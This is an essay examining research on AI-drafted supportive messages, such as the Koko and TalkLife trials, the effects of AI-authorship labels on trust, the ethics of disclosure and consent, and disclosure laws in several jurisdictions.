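People can prefer an AI's text and still want to hear from a person. Wenger and colleagues took the material for their third study from these experiments, yet their participants chose humans 62% of the time. This is probably because they chose a source before reading anything, while Ovsyannikova's participants read both replies before saying which was better.

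#### The wisdom of the crowd

Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, argues in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) that results like these are less remarkable than they look. When many people independently guess an animal's weight, their errors tend to cancel out, and the average is more accurate than most individual guesses. A language model learns from the writing of huge numbers of people, so its reply may resemble an average of how people comfort each other, with the awkward parts removed. Thornton told APS that the result is "a synthesis of human empathy".

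The template study fits this quite well. In its first study, the ten tactics ranked in almost the same order by frequency for the models and the human writers (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98), but the models' writing was much more uniform. The analogy is loose, however, because comforting someone has no single correct answer, unlike estimating an animal's weight. Averaging might remove the odd, personal remark that would have meant the most to a particular reader.

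Thornton's argument weakens the claim that machines are better at empathy than people, because the comparison is between one person and the combined writing of many people. The preference is still real, since a recipient gets one reply and may be glad if it is a good one. Thornton separately compares AI empathy to a placebo and argues that even a clear benefit might not justify using it.

### When a person sends the AI's words

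Koko's recipients got messages from people who had used GPT-3 to help write them. There is less research on this case than on direct comparisons between a human and a machine.

In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) showed people a message in favour of remote work from someone called "JT". Afterwards, they told each reader that JT had written it alone, that JT had used an AI tool to help "refine and present their thoughts", or that an AI tool had written it without JT's help or oversight. The 547 people who correctly recalled the stated author then rated how trustworthy JT seemed, from 1 to 7.

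| Stated author | Social media post | Work email |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.59 | 5.53 |
| JT with an AI tool | 4.80 | 5.38 |
| AI tool alone | 4.15 | 4.11 |

Using AI for the whole message lowered JT's score by about 1.4 points in both settings. Using it for help lowered the score by 0.8 points on social media but by only 0.15 in the work email, a drop that was not statistically significant. The overall findings held when the researchers added back the people they had excluded for misremembering the author.

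This differs from what Reis and colleagues found for medical advice, where a joint human and AI label reduced perceived empathy almost as much as an AI label alone. The wording of the labels may explain the difference. Sahebi and colleagues told readers that the thoughts were JT's own, but Koko's notice, "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", left unclear whose thoughts they were. A recipient who knew that volunteers could send GPT-3's drafts unedited might have reacted more like people who read the message that AI wrote alone. An opinion about remote work is also very different from a message of comfort, whose value depends largely on the sender's sincerity.

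*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier trial that came closer to Koko's setting. In it, 300 supporters from TalkLife, an online peer support platform, each wrote replies to ten existing posts. The researchers randomly gave 139 of them access to HAILEY, an AI tool that suggested sentences to add to their drafts or to replace ones they had written.

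Other TalkLife users then compared pairs of replies to the same post. They judged the reply from the AI-assisted group more empathic 46.9% of the time and the reply from the unassisted group more empathic 37.4% of the time. In the remaining comparisons, they rated the two replies similar. Excluding these ties, they chose the AI-assisted group's reply about 56% of the time.

The raters saw only "Response A" and "Response B", with no labels. After judging empathy, they had to guess whether a human, a computer or both had written each one, so they knew that AI might be involved, but not in which responses. The trial supports the claim that AI can improve a volunteer's words, but it does not show what happens when a recipient learns of the help.

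Based on the guesses, the score for seeming human-written was 69.6% for unassisted replies, 65.4% for replies from the AI-assisted group and 36.5% for replies written by AI alone. Yet raters preferred AI-only replies to unassisted ones about as often as they preferred AI-assisted replies to unassisted ones, so a reply could apparently seem machine-made and still seem more empathic than an unassisted one.

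HAILEY helped most when supporters found writing hard. For these supporters, replies written with AI help were preferred to unassisted ones by 49.1% to 36.0%, compared with 44.6% to 41.5% for other supporters. This is encouraging for a service like Koko, where many helpers had come for help themselves. But HAILEY was much less intrusive than Koko's full drafts, and 22% of the supporters whose habits the researchers classified never consulted it.

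One supporter complained that the suggested replies kept implying the supporter had "been through the same thing" as the person seeking help. One example in the paper is "I know how difficult things can be at work". A volunteer who has never had a job would be making a false claim about their own life by sending that sentence. Morris worried that such words sound inauthentic from a machine, but they may be more misleading from a human, because the recipient has good reason to believe them.

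### Beyond a single message

The people who had written the posts in the TalkLife trial never received the replies. Sharma and colleagues justified measuring the empathy expressed in replies partly by citing psychotherapy research that links empathy with better outcomes. Findings about therapists whom clients know may not apply to a paragraph from a stranger. The link is also a correlation, and clients may see their therapists as more empathic because they are getting better.

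To find out whether support helps people recover, researchers have to measure symptoms over time. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a clinical trial suggesting that a therapy chatbot based on generative AI can reduce symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. That trial tested a whole programme of treatment, so it doesn't show that single messages reduce symptoms, even when people rate them highly.

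Ratings are also a poor guide to how AI support affects relationships. Wenger and colleagues point out that people may value empathy from someone they know differently from empathy from a stranger, and that repeated contact with an AI could change how they see it. Ong worries about "emotional offloading", in which people who always turn to AI for comfort don't learn to handle problems themselves. Loneliness can push people to seek company, so a message that relieves it could be rated highly and still leave someone more isolated a year later. It could also have the opposite effect, if feeling understood gives a person the confidence to call a friend.

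Koko could have looked for some of these effects by asking recipients how they were doing a day or a month later, but Morris reported no such follow-up.

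## What should people be told when AI helps write a supportive message?

A service that sends AI-assisted messages may have up to three duties: to say that it used AI, to say what the AI did, and to get people's consent before experimenting on them. These are easy to confuse because one short notice can seem to cover all three.

### One message and three duties

Suppose a parent tells a peer-support service that they keep snapping at their children and feel like a failure. A volunteer sends this reply:

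> I'm so sorry. That sounds exhausting. Snapping when you're worn out doesn't make you a bad parent. You clearly love your kids, and I'm here if you want to talk.

Below it is a notice: "Written in collaboration with a bot."

The service has now said that it used AI, provided the parent understands "bot" that way, but not what the AI did. The notice would be just as accurate if the AI had only corrected a typo in the volunteer's reply, or if it had written every word and the volunteer had pressed "send" two seconds later. The difference matters especially for the last sentence, because if the AI wrote it, perhaps no person has offered to talk.

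A better notice would be "AI wrote this reply. A volunteer read it and chose to send it." *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) recommends describing the AI's role, as in "AI generated the initial draft", instead of giving a percentage. A percentage doesn't show which part the AI wrote. If it wrote a fifth of the parent's reply, that could be the sympathetic opening or the offer to talk.

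Telling people that AI "edited" a message rather than "generated" it probably won't make clear how much a person contributed. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues put one label or the other on public health posts, and both reduced credibility by about the same amount. They cite Altay and Gilardi's earlier finding that most people take an AI label to mean that AI did everything. The penalty disappeared when a definition explained that AI had played only a limited part. A vague notice may therefore lead people to place too little trust in a volunteer who did most of the writing and give too much credit to one who did none.

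With either notice, the parent could know exactly who wrote the reply but not that the service was comparing their rating with other people's, and they would have no chance to refuse. This is why the dispute over consent at Koko continued after Morris explained that the messages had carried a notice.

Researchers can also get consent while hiding some information at first. Nakano and colleagues told participants they were rating the quality of some texts, and revealed that the study was about AI only after the first ratings. But an IRB had approved the plan, and once told, participants could withdraw with full pay, which 3 of 264 did.

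Morris's claim about exemption from review isn't far-fetched, since Duke Health's IRB exempted an experiment on replies to patients, which Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) describe in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. However, Duke's participants had signed a consent form to join a survey panel and read about invented cases, whereas Koko's recipients had written about their own troubles.

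### Is silence a form of deception?

Now suppose the reply arrives with no notice that AI wrote it, and the parent feels better. The argument against the service is that it obtained part of that comfort by deception, even if every sentence in the reply is kind and sensible. The reply comforts the parent partly because they believe a person wrote it. The service knows that belief is false and could correct it in one sentence, but doesn't.

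Inzlicht and colleagues agree, although their paper defends empathic AI. They call using it without transparency "dishonest and manipulative" and think it unethical for a technology to depend on people's naivety. In The Hastings Center's *AI in Healthcare*, Athmeya Jayaram and Kellie Owens say more tentatively that it "could be a form of deception" for clinicians to send AI drafts under their own names, because patients expect such messages to reflect human judgment.

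The label experiments suggest that some of the comfort, often the smaller part, comes from believing that a person wrote the message. The argument applies only to that part of the comfort. Perry went further in a 2023 article quoted in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, writing that knowing AI produced the words "demolishes any potential" for sensing that someone shares one's pain.

Readers seem to assume that a person wrote a reply even when the service doesn't say so. In the Duke experiment, people were about as satisfied with unlabelled replies as with replies labelled as their clinician's. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients assume a human author unless told otherwise, though they didn't ask participants directly. Similarly, Long and colleagues found that denying the use of AI made posts only slightly more credible than not mentioning it, and the difference could have been chance.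 "We never claimed a person wrote it" is therefore a weak excuse for not disclosing AI use, and it is weaker still for a service like Koko, which had promised "real people".

Because a volunteer was involved, the parent may well be right to think that somebody read their post and wanted to help, but they are wrong if they think that person came up with the words. The experiments that compared human and AI labels didn't separate these beliefs. However, some people in Rubin and colleagues' studies were willing to wait for a person who would only read what they wrote, which suggests that being read matters a good deal. An honest notice can include the fact that somebody read the post.

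### The relief is real

The best reply to the argument is that the message really does make the parent feel better. If a notice makes it less comforting, or leads the parent to ignore it, being honest deprives a distressed person of help. A volunteer who writes badly might also stop answering posts if a label on every draft put readers off.

In *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, Landes and Everett describe a related view, that AI empathy is fake but better than nothing. On this view, it could help where human helpers are exhausted or tend to overlook people from marginalised groups. Jayaram and Owens ask whether it matters more that patients feel cared for than that the empathy is authentic. Neither pair uses this point to defend concealment, nor do Inzlicht and colleagues. Landes and Everett say people must know when AI generated an empathetic statement. They also worry that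 using AI to supply empathy "cheapens" it, by turning a way of connecting with people into a service that companies sell.

Hatherley (2024) argues most clearly against a duty to disclose, in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*. The paper rejects four arguments for the duty, based on risk, patients' rights, patients' autonomy and whether the information is material to them. But it is about machine learning in clinical care, where a program that reads scans helps a patient if its reading is right, whoever or whatever produced it. A supportive message is different because part of what the recipient hopes to get from it is another person's attention.

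Hatherley's other warning, that compulsory disclosure could let people avoid accountability when they misuse a system, applies better here. If the parent had described hitting a child and the AI had still replied with reassurance, a service might point to its notice and say the parent had known a bot was involved. Disclosure shouldn't replace checking what the AI wrote.

There are two main objections to the claim that AI's role needn't be disclosed if a message brings relief. One is that people may want more than relief, such as the sign that they matter which Perry finds in human empathy. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* disputes that empathy must demand something of the giver to provide this sign, citing a study in which people became more empathic after learning that empathy is unlimited. It also questions whether recipients would find such empathy less genuine. The paper may be right that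 empathy needn't be demanding, but a person could still care whether there was anyone behind the message at all. Many people choose a human even when they like AI's replies, which suggests that they do care.

Knowing the source also helps people judge how much weight to give a reply. Inzlicht and colleagues worry that AI may offer unconditional empathy and so validate harmful behaviour. In the example, the reply assures the parent that they aren't a bad parent without finding out what "snapping" involved. That might be a considered opinion if a volunteer who has raised children wrote it, but it means less from an AI that reassures nearly everyone. The parent can't take this into account without knowing who wrote the reply.

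The other answer is that secrecy can damage trust in later messages. UC San Diego Health, which began using AI to draft replies to patients in spring 2023, chose to add an automatic notice. *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* (2025) reports that hundreds of institutions have since adopted the same tool without clear guidelines on telling patients. The article's authors warn that a lack of transparency could make patients doubt that replies are authentic, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*

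Perry's broader worry, reported in Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, is that even sincere messages may seem hollow if people come to assume that AI wrote all of them. Reliable notices could help, because a message without one would be good evidence of a human author. But notices may also remind readers that AI is in use. Long and colleagues describe research by Jakesch and others in which people distrusted text they suspected was AI-written, especially when they knew that human and AI texts were mixed. A service that labels only some of its AI-assisted messages could therefore raise suspicion without giving readers good reason to trust that the unlabeled ones were written by a person.

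### What disclosure cost in messages to patients

The Duke experiment gives one estimate of how much a notice reduces the help a message provides. In late 2023, 1,455 members of a patient panel read invented exchanges about a medication refill, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan. Physicians wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which physicians checked and changed very little. The researchers randomly gave each reply an AI label, a human label or no label.

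On five-point scales, AI-written messages raised satisfaction by 0.30 points and the feeling of being cared for by 0.43. The AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with the human label, and by 0.09 compared with no label. Of the responses to messages with the AI label, 78% expressed satisfaction, compared with 81% for messages with no label.

Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the label's effect depended on who had really written the reply, so these figures can be added. Compared with a physician's reply that had no label, an AI reply with an honest label should score about

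0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 points higher.

On these numbers, patients would be better off with AI replies that carry a notice than with the physicians' own replies, so a hospital couldn't easily argue that it had to hide the AI to help them. The notice also had much the same negative effect for the possible cancer as for the refill, though the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

Disclosure probably does more harm when the message is meant as emotional support. A patient who asks about a side effect mainly needs a correct answer, and the participants only imagined asking. They were also older and better educated than the rest of the panel. Still, the experiment suggests that disclosure needn't ruin a message that is useful in other ways. A supportive reply can also be useful, for example by suggesting something the parent could try at bedtime.

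The researchers then asked participants to rank five possible notices. The favourite, which 33% put first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Duke has decided to use it. Cavalier and colleagues attribute its appeal to brevity, but it also obscures what the AI did. If GPT-3.5 drafted the reply and the doctor changed a few words, saying that Dr. T. wrote it is misleading, and "automated tools" could mean a spellchecker. The team had written all five notices partly to make patients comfortable, so a preference for this one doesn't show that it informed them.

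Cavalier and colleagues also mention letting each patient choose whether to receive information about AI. They think this would be hard for hospitals, but it should be easier for a peer-support service that already asks people questions before they post. The service could explain that volunteers may send replies written by AI and ask whether the person wants such replies. People could then decline them in advance, which isn't possible when the only notice is at the bottom of a finished message.

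### When people find out afterwards

Long and colleagues compared early disclosure with later discovery. They showed 1,500 US adults four social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Some participants saw an AI label on every post. Others saw no label and then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for posts like these and had decided not to say so. As far as the researchers knew, AI had not produced any of the posts.

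The early label lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, but it lowered trust in the CDC, which had sent them, by only 0.01 points. The later revelation lowered trust in the CDC by 0.51 points.

The paper also says that people who saw an early label knew 17% less of the posts' content, which would be a serious cost. But that figure seems to come from a model of the odds of answering a question correctly. Its estimate of −0.19 means that the label multiplied the odds by

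e^−0.19 ≈ 0.83

which is a fall of 17% in the odds, not in knowledge. Participants answered 79% of questions correctly on average. Starting from there, the label would reduce the share of correct answers to about 76%.

The effect on trust should go in the same direction for emotional support, since few people like to find out that an organisation kept something from them, but its size may differ. Participants learned of a deliberate cover-up from the press, which is worse than finding a disclosure on a help page. They also hadn't confided in the CDC. Someone who has told a stranger about their marriage might feel much more betrayed, or might be too relieved to mind. Because participants rated the posts before the revelation, the study can't show whether they would have valued them less afterwards.

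Nakano and colleagues tested that more directly with 261 Japanese participants, who read texts such as encyclopedia entries, thank-you letters and a letter encouraging a friend in hospital, and rated each author. The researchers then told them what share of the sentences AI had supposedly generated or edited, highlighted those sentences, and asked them to rate the author again. They chose the share at random, from 0% to 100%, though AI had written all the texts.

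Ratings fell further as the stated share of AI involvement increased. Ratings of trustworthiness, caring and likability fell more for personal letters than for factual writing. For caring, the extra drop was about half a point per question on a seven-point scale. Competence ratings, however, fell less for the letters. One participant, on learning that AI had a part in 30% of an encouragement letter, wrote, "I just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice."

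This is much closer to peer support than a CDC post, and it suggests that learning about the AI can change how a reader sees the sender even after the words have made a good impression. But participants were reading letters from invented authors to other people. They also answered the same questions twice, with the AI's sentences highlighted in between, which probably encouraged them to change their ratings. And no group learned about the AI before reading, so the study doesn't show that finding out later is worse than knowing from the start. A better test for a support service would randomly assign consenting recipients to be told before or after they read a reply, and then check whether they used the service again.

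### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. They must state prominently that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. The statement must appear at the beginning of an email and throughout an online chat. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services Bill (AB 3030)* lists the law as in force since 1 January 2025.

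Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. This exemption is sensible if the aim is to catch medical errors, but patients may still falsely believe that the doctor wrote the message. UC San Diego's notice, which tells patients when a clinician used an AI draft, probably goes further than this law requires.

The law wouldn't normally cover a volunteer at an independent peer-support charity, because the charity isn't a clinic or a doctor's office. If a clinic ran the same service, it would need a notice on AI-generated messages about a patient's health, even if an unlicensed volunteer reviewed them. The same unedited draft might not need a notice if a doctor reviewed and sent it.

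Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, mainly restricts what AI can do in therapy. Licensed professionals may use AI for supporting tasks but may not let it conduct therapeutic communication with clients. If they record or transcribe a session, they need written consent to use AI for some of those tasks. The Act exempts peer support by people with lived experience of mental health conditions or recovery from substance use. Many volunteers on a service like Koko would probably qualify, but it is unclear whether the exemption applies when AI writes the supportive messages.

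Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, House Bill 452, covers AI that has conversations with users like those they might have with a therapist. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before someone first uses it, again if they return after more than a week, and whenever they ask. The law probably doesn't cover a single AI-drafted reply sent by a volunteer, because the recipient isn't having a conversation with the AI.

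Article 50 of the EU AI Act, originally scheduled to apply from 2 August 2026, has a similar gap. Companies must ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. In a service like Koko's, this would protect the volunteer who uses the drafting tool, not the recipient. The article's disclosure rule for AI-generated text covers only text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, not a private message of comfort. Developers must also make AI output detectable by machines, but the parent would not see the marking unless their messaging app displayed it. An independent volunteer service could probably comply with all four laws and still send the parent an AI-written reply without a notice.
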